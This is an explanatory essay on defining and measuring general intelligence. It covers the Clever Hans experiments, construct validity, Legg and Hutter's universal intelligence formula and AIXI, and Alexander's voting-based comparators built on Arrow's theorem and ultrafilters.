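# Whether general intelligence can be defined apart from charisma, social environment and human judgement

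## What it means to separate intelligence from charm, setting and judges

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of task. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions, and they disagree partly about what a definition should leave out. In this field, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. The evidence people use to compare agents' intelligence usually also reflects the agents' charm, their social environment and the judges' taste. Some researchers try to define intelligence so that none of these matters, for instance by counting only rewards that follow from a rule or a checkable outcome. Others count skill with people as part of intelligence.

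### Clever Hans

The horse Clever Hans is the best-known warning about such evidence. In 1904 his owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, showed him daily in a Berlin courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. When someone asked him to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, told the time, spelled words using a numbered table of letters and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Pfungst (1911) reports in *Clever Hans* that experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14. Fraud looked unlikely, because Hans also answered strangers when his master was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no deliberate signals.

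Pfungst, who worked at the Psychological Institute in Berlin, ran experiments on the horse that October and November, mainly by varying what the questioner knew. When Hans was shown a numeral that nobody else present could see, he tapped the right number in 8% of 49 attempts. When the questioner knew the numeral, Hans was right in 98% of 42. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and the experimenter whispered another, so only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men shared their numbers, he got 29 of 31. The two kinds of trial alternated, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures.

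Pfungst then varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He tried hard to see the questioner but, as far as Pfungst could tell, never looked at the objects he was asked to count.

The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing it. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20 times. Pfungst's success in getting the answer 7 rose from 53% in the first half of his trials to 96% in the second, which he attributed to his own practice and not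 to the horse.

He thought it very unlikely that von Osten had trained the horse to follow signals. He also did not think Hans was merely stupid. The questioner did the arithmetic, but the horse noticed movements too small for most people to see, paid attention for long stretches and remembered which response went with which movement.

### Three influences on a score

Charm, setting and judges are separate possible sources of error in an intelligence score. Charisma, the capacity to influence and attract other people through manner, speech and presence, is a trait of the agent. The agent carries it into every setting, where it affects whoever is present. The social environment is the situation in which the agent acts, including its teachers, rivals and available help. Human judgement is part of the measuring instrument.

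A likeable pupil takes an oral examination. Her charm is her own trait, but it may have led a teacher to give her extra help all year, and that help is part of her social environment. The examiner then warms to her and marks a vague answer generously. Moving to another school would have changed the help she received, whereas a different examiner would change her mark but not her knowledge.

The generous mark clearly overstates what she knows. The extra help is harder to classify, since she may have learned more because of it, and a test of her knowledge should reflect that. Her score would mislead only someone who wanted to know how well she learns. Similarly, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that a person with a great capacity to learn may know little for lack of schooling, and that it would be a mistake to call that person unintelligent.

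Charm, setting and judges were hard to separate in the Berlin courtyard. The questioner made up most of the horse's social environment, since he supplied the problems, the bread and carrots, and the cue. The spectators acted as judges, and they took the way Hans moved as a sign of thought. If the questioner moved his head late, Hans stopped his hoof in mid-air, which looked like a pupil catching his own error. An energetic final tap with the left foot looked like certainty. The charisma was mostly von Osten's, and what Pfungst called his "apostolic exterior" had a strong effect on his admirers.

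Each influence calls for a different remedy. A tester can hide the agent's identity from the judge or do without a judge, and can test two agents in the same setting. Charisma is harder to separate because it is part of the agent, so the tester can only block the channel through which it works or try to subtract its effect. But blocking that channel can also remove useful information. Legg and Hutter note that a purely written test keeps out the tester's bias, but that with so little contact the tester may miss a language problem or even poor eyesight.

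### Construct, validity and confounding

Psychologists use the word construct for the attribute a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score it yields. Intelligence and anxiety are constructs, and neither can be measured directly the way length can with a ruler. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws this contrast for tests of AI systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the distinction to mathematics tests, where people look up a language model's score to learn whether it can do mathematics, and the score only estimates that ability.

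Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it about the construct. The American Educational Research Association's 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* attach validity to interpretations of scores and reject the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. For example, Hans's 98% was good evidence that he would stop at the right tap when an informed questioner stood in view, but it was worthless as evidence that he could read numerals. The Standards describe two ways for an interpretation to go wrong: something outside the construct may affect the score, or the test may miss part of the construct.

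A confounding factor is something that changes an agent's score, differs between the agents under comparison, and is not what the tester means to measure. When educators likened Hans to a 13-year-old, the head movements met all three conditions. They raised his score, a child doing written sums gets no such help, and nobody had set out to measure skill at reading posture. A hint that raised every candidate's score by the same amount would not have changed the ranking, and the movements would have been a legitimate part of the test if its purpose had been to find out who reads posture best.

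One way to look for contamination in a score is to check what else it correlates with. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of tests for language models, explains the usual requirement that scores correlate with tests of similar attributes and only with those. AI tests can fail this requirement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks, cites a 2024 finding that models' rankings on many safety tests correlate strongly with a general capability score. A high ranking on such a test may therefore reflect capability more than safety. But researchers must first decide which attributes are similar. If intelligence scores correlated with charm, a researcher who considered the two similar would expect the correlation, while one who didn't would see it as contamination.

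The decision to separate intelligence from charm, setting and judges belongs to the definition, which states what intelligence is. A measure is a rule that gives each agent a number consistent with the definition, and a practical test is a procedure that someone can carry out in limited time to estimate that number. Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula turns this definition into a measure that no computer can calculate exactly, so any practical test has to rely on a sample.

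They defend the distinction between defining intelligence and testing for it by comparing intelligence to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. The psychologist Edwin Boring took the opposite view in 1923, when he said that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Taken literally, this means no factor can confound a test, because whatever raises the score is part of intelligence. Putting blinders on a horse can fix a test by keeping the horse from reading people, but someone still has to decide whether skill at reading people belongs in the definition.

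### Agent, environment and reward

The formal definitions describe every task in terms of an agent, an environment and a reward. When a dog learns to sit, the dog is the agent. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including the trainer, the room and the bag of treats. The treat is the reward, a signal of how well the agent is doing, which is a number in the formal models. Legg and Hutter use this scheme because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog, or to most machines, but a reward works for any agent that can learn from it.

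Their example is a coin game. A player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, the fallen coins are its observation and the dollar is its reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

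The reward in that game is objective, meaning that a rule or a checkable outcome fixes it and no person scores the attempt. Other rewards depend on people. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) gives gold from a mine and positive ratings on a website as two examples of what reward numbers might stand for. Charm may well improve the ratings, but it will not get gold out of the ground. The formal scheme has no separate place for judges, so an examiner who gives marks is part of the environment, along with the agent's friends and rivals. A theorist who wants to exclude human judgement therefore has to choose environments whose rewards do not depend on it.

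An objective reward removes the judge's taste from the score, but people can still be wrong about how the agent earned it. Hans the horse earned carrots by tapping the correct number of times. Arithmetic fixed the right answers and any bystander could count the taps, yet Hans had found an easier method than calculating. More varied environments would have exposed him quickly, because his method failed when he could see no one who knew the answer. This is one attraction of a definition that, like Legg and Hutter's, requires success across a wide range of environments.

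### Charm and ability in one score

Suppose a judge's score equals an agent's ability plus half of its charm. Agent A has ability 60 and charm 80, so it scores 60 + 40 = 100. Agent B has ability 70 and charm 40, so it scores 70 + 20 = 90. The judge ranks A above B, although B has more ability.

A tester might remove charm by subtracting half of it from each score, which puts B ahead of A, 70 to 60. This correction requires both a measurement of charm and the right weight. An analyst who believed charm counted for only a quarter would subtract 20 from A and 10 from B, leaving them tied at 80. Statistical methods for removing unwanted influences depend on similar estimates.

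A tester who holds charm equal doesn't need to know its weight. One actor could read out both sets of answers, or the judge could see only typescripts. If both agents had charm 60, A would score 90 and B 100. In this example the ten-point gap is the same at any fixed level of charm, because charm simply adds to the score. The gap would depend on the level if judges listened more closely to charming people, because ability would then add more to a charming agent's score.

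The remaining choice is to count charm as an ability. Then A's score stays at 100 and B's at 90, so A is more intelligent. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give charm. A leads if the weight is above one quarter, and B leads if it is below.

The four numbers and the formula are the same under each of these treatments, so they give no reason to choose one over another. Removing charm or holding it equal makes sense only if charm is a confounding factor that lies outside intelligence. If charm is part of intelligence, a test that excludes it misses part of the construct. Charm may also be partly a product of ability. If A worked out what pleases this judge by careful observation, subtracting all of A's charm would also subtract some of A's ability.

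A stated purpose can sometimes decide between A and B. An employer who needs a proofreader would choose B, and one who needs a negotiator might prefer A. General intelligence has no single purpose, so two people can agree about every score and still disagree about which agent is more intelligent.

### Five positions

Researchers have given five main accounts of what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter define it as an agent's expected reward across all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Alexander compares agents two at a time instead of assigning each a single number, and treats environments as voters that each back the agent that earns more reward in them. The proposal covers "well-defined, rational, emotionless tasks", and Alexander warns that applying it to human beings could be dangerous. Psychologists in the tradition of Charles Spearman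 equate intelligence with g, the general factor that accounts for the positive correlations between scores on different mental tests. A fourth view ties intelligence to a setting. Anne Anastasi, for example, described it as the combination of abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture". A fifth view holds that intelligence depends on those who judge it, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes by convincing a human judge that it is human.

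Defenders of these positions disagree on three points. The first is whether any choice of environments is neutral, given that a different choice can reverse a ranking of agents. The second is whether charisma is an ability, like reasoning, or a resource, like money. The third is whether an agent that succeeds at tasks with objective rewards will also succeed at work whose results no rule can check.

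## Intelligence as reward across all computable environments

To define intelligence for machines, Legg and Hutter first collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists such as Alfred Binet, David Wechsler and Robert Sternberg and looked for common features. In these definitions, an individual interacts with an outside situation and succeeds or fails at it, which implies a goal. The psychologists also stressed learning and adaptation, so the situation must include things the individual doesn't expect. Legg and Hutter combined these features into an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

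A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly, among other things. Legg and Hutter agree that all of these help an agent achieve goals, but their definition lists no mental faculties. They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, so a machine with faculties unknown in humans could qualify. To turn the informal definition into a number, they replaced each phrase in it with something exact.

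### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation o and a reward r between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action a from a finite list, such as left, right, up and down. This produces a history, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. Legg and Hutter write the agent as π, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history, and the environment as μ, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. Neither rule specifies a mechanism, so π could describe a program or a person pressing buttons.

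In the coin game, where a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, μ is a short table. With fair coins, a guess of one head wins with probability 1/2, and a guess of zero or two wins with probability 1/4. An agent that guesses at random wins a third of the time.

If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, the environment is different. Two heads come up with probability 0.64, one head with 0.32 and none with 0.04, so the agent that always guesses one head wins only 32% of the rounds. An agent that counts the heads and switches to guessing two will soon win 64%, and counting also works well with fair coins.

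When rewards convey the goal, an agent must discover what the task is before it can solve it, so a low score may reflect a failure at either step. Legg and Hutter take this drawback from research on animals.

### A total reward of at most 1

An agent's success in one environment has to be a single number, but adding up rewards does not settle which agent is better. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average reward of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900.

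The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. If rewards lose 5% of their value per cycle, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles ahead counts for about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than 20 cycles ahead. Any fixed rate suits some tasks better than others. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without such an adjustable setting, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. They define an agent's value V in an environment as its expected total reward. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg adds that this covers every possible preference between early and late rewards, because some of the environments give rewards early and others give them late.

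The coin game as described breaks the rule, because a player who can win a dollar in every round can win without limit. If round n pays 1/2ⁿ instead, the total cannot exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. With fair coins, always guessing one head then has a value of 1/2, guessing at random 1/3, and always guessing two heads 1/4.

### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter take a "wide range of environments" to mean every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, which is the largest set they consider reasonable. This means nobody has to pick the environments by hand. A larger set would include environments with no finite description. Nobody could test an agent in those by computer, and most would have little structure to learn.

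The restriction still allows for chance. A program cannot predict a coin toss, but it can represent the 1/2 probability of heads. As far as anyone knows, the restriction also allows for the physical world. Legg and Hutter point out that no law of standard physics, including quantum theory, requires a process that a computer could not in principle simulate.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight if the total is to be finite. The weights must shrink towards zero, so some environments count for far more than others. Legg and Hutter give the larger weights to simpler environments, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

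An agent does not know which environment it is in, and many hypotheses fit what it has seen. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone predicts 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler. If a preference for simple hypotheses is part of intelligence, agents that have it should score higher on average, and giving simple environments more weight has that effect.

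More intelligent agents will not do better in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. In the 13th round, he shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say no and survive, and so do better in this game, which is one of the environments in the set. But the version in which the man keeps handing over money is simpler, so it carries more weight.

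*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Anyone who rejects it still needs weights that shrink, and has to find another reason to give some environments larger weights than others.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the formula

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is essentially the length of the shortest program that describes it.

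An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of program length halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the sum of its values multiplied by these weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

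Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because Occam's razor is about which hypotheses are likely to be true. A complex environment can still be easy, since one that takes a long program to describe might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Υ also avoids an objection based on the "no free lunch" theorem, which does not apply to Υ because its weights are so unequal. Roughly, the theorem is that if all possible problems count equally, no method does better than any other on average, which would make general intelligence impossible.

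### Agents with memory and foresight

An agent that acts at random has a low Υ, though not zero, since some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter compare it with an agent that keeps a simple table recording, for each observation, the rewards that followed each action. This agent takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise, which is enough to exploit some regularity in a great many environments.

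It is not enough in an environment that rewards alternation. The agent can choose up or down, and its observation is always blank. In cycle k it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its last two actions were different, and nothing otherwise. The first possible reward comes in cycle 3, after two actions, so an agent that always alternates earns a total of 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4.

An agent that cannot recall its last action cannot reliably do the opposite. If it chooses up with a fixed probability p, two successive actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Its value is therefore at most 1/8, which is what the random agent gets. The table-keeping agent can do much worse. If it settles on one action, it takes that action 95% of the time, so successive actions differ only 9.5% of the time. An agent that remembers its last action can switch every time and get the full 1/4.

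Legg and Hutter's next agent has this kind of memory, because its table also covers its last two actions, observations and rewards. It can adapt to any regularity that the simpler agent can, and they conclude informally that its universal intelligence is higher. The simpler agent could still earn more reward in some environments, because a bigger table takes longer to fill.

In an environment modelled on a playground slide, the agent has to plan, and memory does not help. Resting at the bottom in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down in the next cycle, and sliding in cycle k gives 2^(−k). Over the first two cycles, resting twice gives 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64, while climbing and then sliding gives 16/64. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, whereas one that adds up the next two rewards climbs.

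### Why Deep Blue scores low

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very low universal intelligence. Its value is high in chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

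Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program for chess had 12 bits and the shortest programs for two simple environments had 3 and 5 bits. A perfect chess player that earned nothing in the simple environments would score 1/4,096. A beginner that earned half the reward in each simple environment and nothing at chess would score 1/16 + 1/64, or 320 times as much. A real chess program is much longer than 12 bits, so the gap would be wider.

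Legg acknowledges that, by the same arithmetic, an agent able to predict only the sequences 0000… and 1111… would outscore Deep Blue, and that most people would expect the reverse. The sequence predictor is just as narrow as Deep Blue, so its lead comes entirely from the weights. Legg replies that such cases arise only with artificial specialists, because any person who can play chess can also learn to continue a row of zeros.

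### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter defined some years before the measure. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially gives simpler ones a higher probability, using the same 2^(−K) weights as the measure. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted them well and lowers that of the others. It then works through the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. It explores when the information seems likely to increase its later reward, and stops once it is sure enough of its surroundings.

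AIXI has the highest weighted total across all computable environments, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that this holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine, the universal computer on which program length is counted. A specialist may still beat AIXI in a particular environment, such as chess, because AIXI would first have to learn the game.

AIXI ranks first by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. Its first place is therefore not independent evidence for the measure. A separate theorem of Hutter's provides better support: AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. The theorem covers many of the standard problems in machine learning and suggests that an agent with a very high Υ would be powerful and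 flexible. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

### Judges, culture, bodies and possessions

A program determines every reward, and the agent's score is calculated from those rewards without a judge. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) criticize the Turing test because its outcome can change with the judges. The set of computable environments does include a program that simulates an examiner who is swayed by flattery, but this examiner applies the same preferences to every agent and doesn't affect how the agent's other results count.

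Universal intelligence covers every computable task and weights each by program length, so no culture selects the tasks. Psychologists who write an intelligence test, by contrast, have to decide how many verbal, logical and visual problems to include, and Legg and Hutter observe that these decisions reflect the psychologists' values and theories. Legg and Hutter trust computation as a foundation because all the models of computation proposed so far are equally powerful, which suggests that the concept is not the product of one culture. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* also offers a variant for testers who want to favour knowledge of the world. They can measure each environment's complexity relative to a body of text such as Wikipedia, so that environments related to the text need shorter programs. The measure would then depend on culture through the choice of text.

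The agent π is only a rule for choosing actions, so its limbs, eyes and face are part of the environment, which turns actions into effects and effects into observations. For example, the agent chooses its words, but its voice is part of the environment. All agents face the same environments through the same channels, so strong arms or a pleasant voice cannot raise one agent's score above another's. Possessions, such as money, are also part of an environment's state, and every agent that enters that environment starts with the same ones.

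The separation is less clean for real agents, because someone has to connect them to the test. Legg gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who could achieve very little without his motorised wheelchair and talking computer but would still be highly intelligent. Legg therefore takes "intelligent" to mean that an agent would do well in some reasonable test set-up. A blind person may need an oral test, and a bored child may need a bribe. A precise score requires specifying the set-up, and deciding which set-ups are reasonable takes human judgement.

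The source of rewards is a similar problem. Outside artificial games, rewards do not come from the world. The pain of touching something hot, for example, arises inside the person. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate scheme would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. They make the goal system part of the environment for convenience. They could not make it part of the agent, because the agent could then give itself the maximum reward.

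The sum includes social situations among many other environments. Genewein and colleagues note that the set contains all computable cooperative tasks, so an agent that cannot cooperate will lose reward. But environments with shorter programs get more weight. A partner that copies the agent's last move takes a very short program, so learning to deal with it adds something to Υ. The ability to win over a roomful of people with memories and moods adds almost nothing, because simulating them would take an enormous program. The measure gives charm no special weight, although critics dispute whether charisma and wealth belong in the same category.

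### The claim to objectivity and the reference machine

Legg and Hutter state that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria" and is "in no way anthropocentric". Because much of the human brain is specialised for signals from the human senses, they think it possible that people would not score much higher on their measure than some machine learning algorithms. They say that only experiments could settle the matter.

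Legg and Hutter qualify the first claim themselves. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so K depends on the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so switching machines lengthens a program by at most the length of the interpreter. They expect this to be a small number of bits for reasonable machines. But the number appears in an exponent, so if the interpreters are 10 bits long, an environment's weight can rise or fall by a factor of up to 1,024. They admit that this may change which of two agents ranks higher.

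They expect the choice of reference machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple, and they report that natural choices made little difference to the ranking of their simple agents. One precaution would be to limit the reference machine's complexity. Legg also reports Peter Dayan's suggestion to let the agent keep its memory from one test environment to the next so that it could adapt to the machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that nobody had found an elegant solution. Genewein and colleagues still accept that the choice may matter in practice, and Hutter and Jan Leike have proved that a bad choice can do serious damage. The claim to objectivity therefore holds only after someone has chosen a reference machine.

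### Limits that Legg and Hutter accept

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. A tester could estimate it by generating programs at random, running the agent in each resulting environment and weighting the scores by program length. The tester could also go through the programs from shortest to longest, resetting the agent each time so that it could not learn the order. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also accounts for running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already does this for puzzles such as continuing the letters a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and people have taken it with plausible results. But its puzzles test only prediction, and the agent cannot influence what happens next.

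The measure also ignores how an agent works inside. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up each reply in an impossibly large table, and many people would deny that such a machine is intelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that if a table achieved goals across a wide range of environments, they would not care that it was a table. They argue similarly that understanding and consciousness already contribute to Υ if they improve an agent's performance somewhere, and are irrelevant to building capable machines if they make no measurable difference.

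Some definitions, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, require an intelligent agent to make the best use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They do regard intelligence per unit of computation as a central goal of AI research. Their measure does reflect efficiency with data, because an agent that needs less experience to learn a task will usually collect more reward, which raises its Υ.

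Genewein and colleagues mention a further criticism, that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. They use the measure as a formal background for discussing the range from human-level AI to superintelligence, rather than applying it literally. They suggest that anyone who finds the set of environments too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. Such a score would better measure an agent's usefulness to people, but people would again be choosing the tasks.

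## Comparing two agents by letting environments vote

Universal intelligence gives every agent a score, but Alexander points out that nearly all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100 bits and hardly affect that score. In 2019 he proposed dropping the scores and determining only which of two agents is more intelligent. A rule for deciding this is an intelligence comparator.

In Alexander's proposal, each environment votes for the agent that earns the larger total reward in it, or for a tie if the totals are equal. He assumes that agents and environments are deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same action or reward. He also allows negative rewards, which work as punishments, as long as every agent's total reward converges to a finite number.

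The votes don't reflect margins, so a lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by arguing that for every environment there is another that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large, so the size of a lead depends partly on the units. Elo ratings in chess also count only wins, losses and draws.

### Majority voting and cycles

The obvious way to count the votes is by majority, but this can fail with as few as three environments. Suppose agents A, B and C earn these rewards:

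| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Environment 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Environment 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Environments 1, 2 and 3 rank the agents ABC, BCA and CAB respectively. A beats B in environments 1 and 3, B beats C in 1 and 2, and C beats A in 2 and 3, so the majority verdicts form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the same three rankings. A numerical measure cannot produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order. If the three environments had equal weight, for example, the agents would tie with 6 points each.

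Cycles also occur in real tests. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined language models' results in 57 subjects, treating measurements such as accuracy and speed as voters, and found cycles in 51 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a ranking of 15 models on a history test, GPT-3.5 moved above Claude 3 Opus, although neither model's results had changed.

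### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of counting votes solves the problem. Suppose there are finitely many voters and at least three candidates, and a rule turns every possible combination of the voters' rankings into an overall ranking without cycles. Arrow required the rule to have two properties. Unanimity means that if every voter prefers x to y, the overall ranking puts x above y. Independence means that the overall order of x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two. He showed that any rule with both properties is a dictatorship, in which one voter's strict preferences always prevail. Majority voting is not a dictatorship, but it can produce cycles, and averaging ranks violates independence.

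To apply the theorem, Alexander imagines an election between three statements: A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, and neither is. An environment in which A earns more reward ranks the statement favoring A first, the tie second and the statement favoring B last. Arrow's theorem doesn't fit this election perfectly, because it assumes that voters can have any combination of preferences, whereas environments' votes in different comparisons are connected through the agents' rewards. Alexander concedes that this may allow other solutions, but he expects them to be hard to find.

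Anyone who tests agents on a finite number of tasks therefore has to give up some desirable property of the comparison. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes a pentathlon in which agent C beats A in most events and also beats B in most events. A rule based on head-to-head results picks C, while two common rules that award points for places rank A and C equal. The points rules have a different advantage, which is that if two separate groups of events produce the same winner, combining the groups never changes the result. No rule that always names a definite winner can have both advantages, so Lanctot and colleagues favour one that gives each agent a probability of winning.

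Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting also works if the rankings have enough structure. For example, it is enough that the models can be arranged in a line so that each measurement ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. This was true in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measurements they tried.

### Ultrafilters

Arrow's theorem applies only to finitely many voters, and there are infinitely many environments. In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that with infinitely many voters, a rule can satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, explains how Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann then characterised all such rules. Each rule determines which sets of voters are decisive, meaning that they get their way whenever they agree. The decisive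 sets always form an ultrafilter, which is a collection of sets that meets four conditions:

- The empty set is not decisive.
- A decisive set remains decisive if more voters join it.
- For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all other voters is decisive.
- If two sets are decisive, so is their overlap.

The last condition is stranger than the others. In the example above, environments 1 and 3 form a majority, and so do 1 and 2, but their overlap, environment 1, does not. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, remark that nobody would think of this condition from experience with ordinary elections, but they adopt it because it prevents cycles.

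With finitely many voters, the four conditions always produce a dictator. Suppose there are three voters. Either voter 1 alone is decisive, or voters 2 and 3 together are. If voters 2 and 3 are, then either voter 2 alone is decisive, or voters 1 and 3 together are. If voters 1 and 3 are also decisive, then so is the overlap of {2, 3} and {1, 3}, which is voter 3 alone. The same elimination works for any finite number of voters.

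With infinitely many voters, the elimination can go on forever. An ultrafilter is called free if no single voter is decisive. No finite set of voters can be decisive in a free ultrafilter either, because elimination within that set would eventually leave a single decisive voter.

### Alexander's comparator

In Alexander's definition, an electorate is an infinite sequence of environments together with an ultrafilter. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B under that electorate if the set of environments where A earns more reward is decisive. B is more intelligent if the set where B earns more is decisive, and the two are equally intelligent if the set where they tie is decisive. The conditions on ultrafilters guarantee that exactly one of these three sets is decisive. The result depends only on A and B, so adding another agent cannot reverse it the way adding Llama-2 did.

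Alexander is mainly interested in free ultrafilters, because with any other ultrafilter a single environment decides every comparison. He proves that no single environment is adequate for this. For any agent A and any environment, we can build an agent B that repeats the actions A took there, in the same order, and ignores every observation and reward. Since the environment is deterministic, B earns exactly what A earned. A test with only this environment would rate B as intelligent as A, even though B only follows a fixed list of actions.

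The comparator is transitive, so it has no cycles. Suppose A is more intelligent than B, and B is more intelligent than C. Then the set of environments where A beats B is decisive, and so is the set where B beats C. The overlap of two decisive sets is also decisive. In every environment in the overlap, A earns more than B, which earns more than C. The set where A beats C therefore contains the overlap, and any set that contains a decisive set is decisive, so A is more intelligent than C.

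With a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can affect the result. An agent could lose in each of the first billion environments and still count as the more intelligent one. Any practical test is finite, so its results would be evidence only if the tester had reason to think the pattern continued. Universal intelligence has the opposite bias, since a few simple environments can determine most of the score. Alexander accepts that his comparators are useless for actual calculations, but values them because they are simple enough to allow proofs about how changing an agent affects its intelligence.

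### Teams

One of these theorems concerns teams. Alexander defines the team of A and B as an agent that waits for its first observation, which is a number. If the number is even, the team acts as A would from then on, and if it is odd, as B would. He proves that if A is more intelligent than A′ and B is more intelligent than B′, the team of A and B is more intelligent than the team of A′ and B′.

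The proof uses the rule that either a set of environments or its complement is decisive. Suppose the environments with an even first observation are decisive. The set of environments where A beats A′ is also decisive, and so is the overlap of the two sets. In every environment in the overlap, the first team acts as A and the second as A′, so the first team wins. If the environments with an odd first observation are decisive instead, the same argument works with B and B′.

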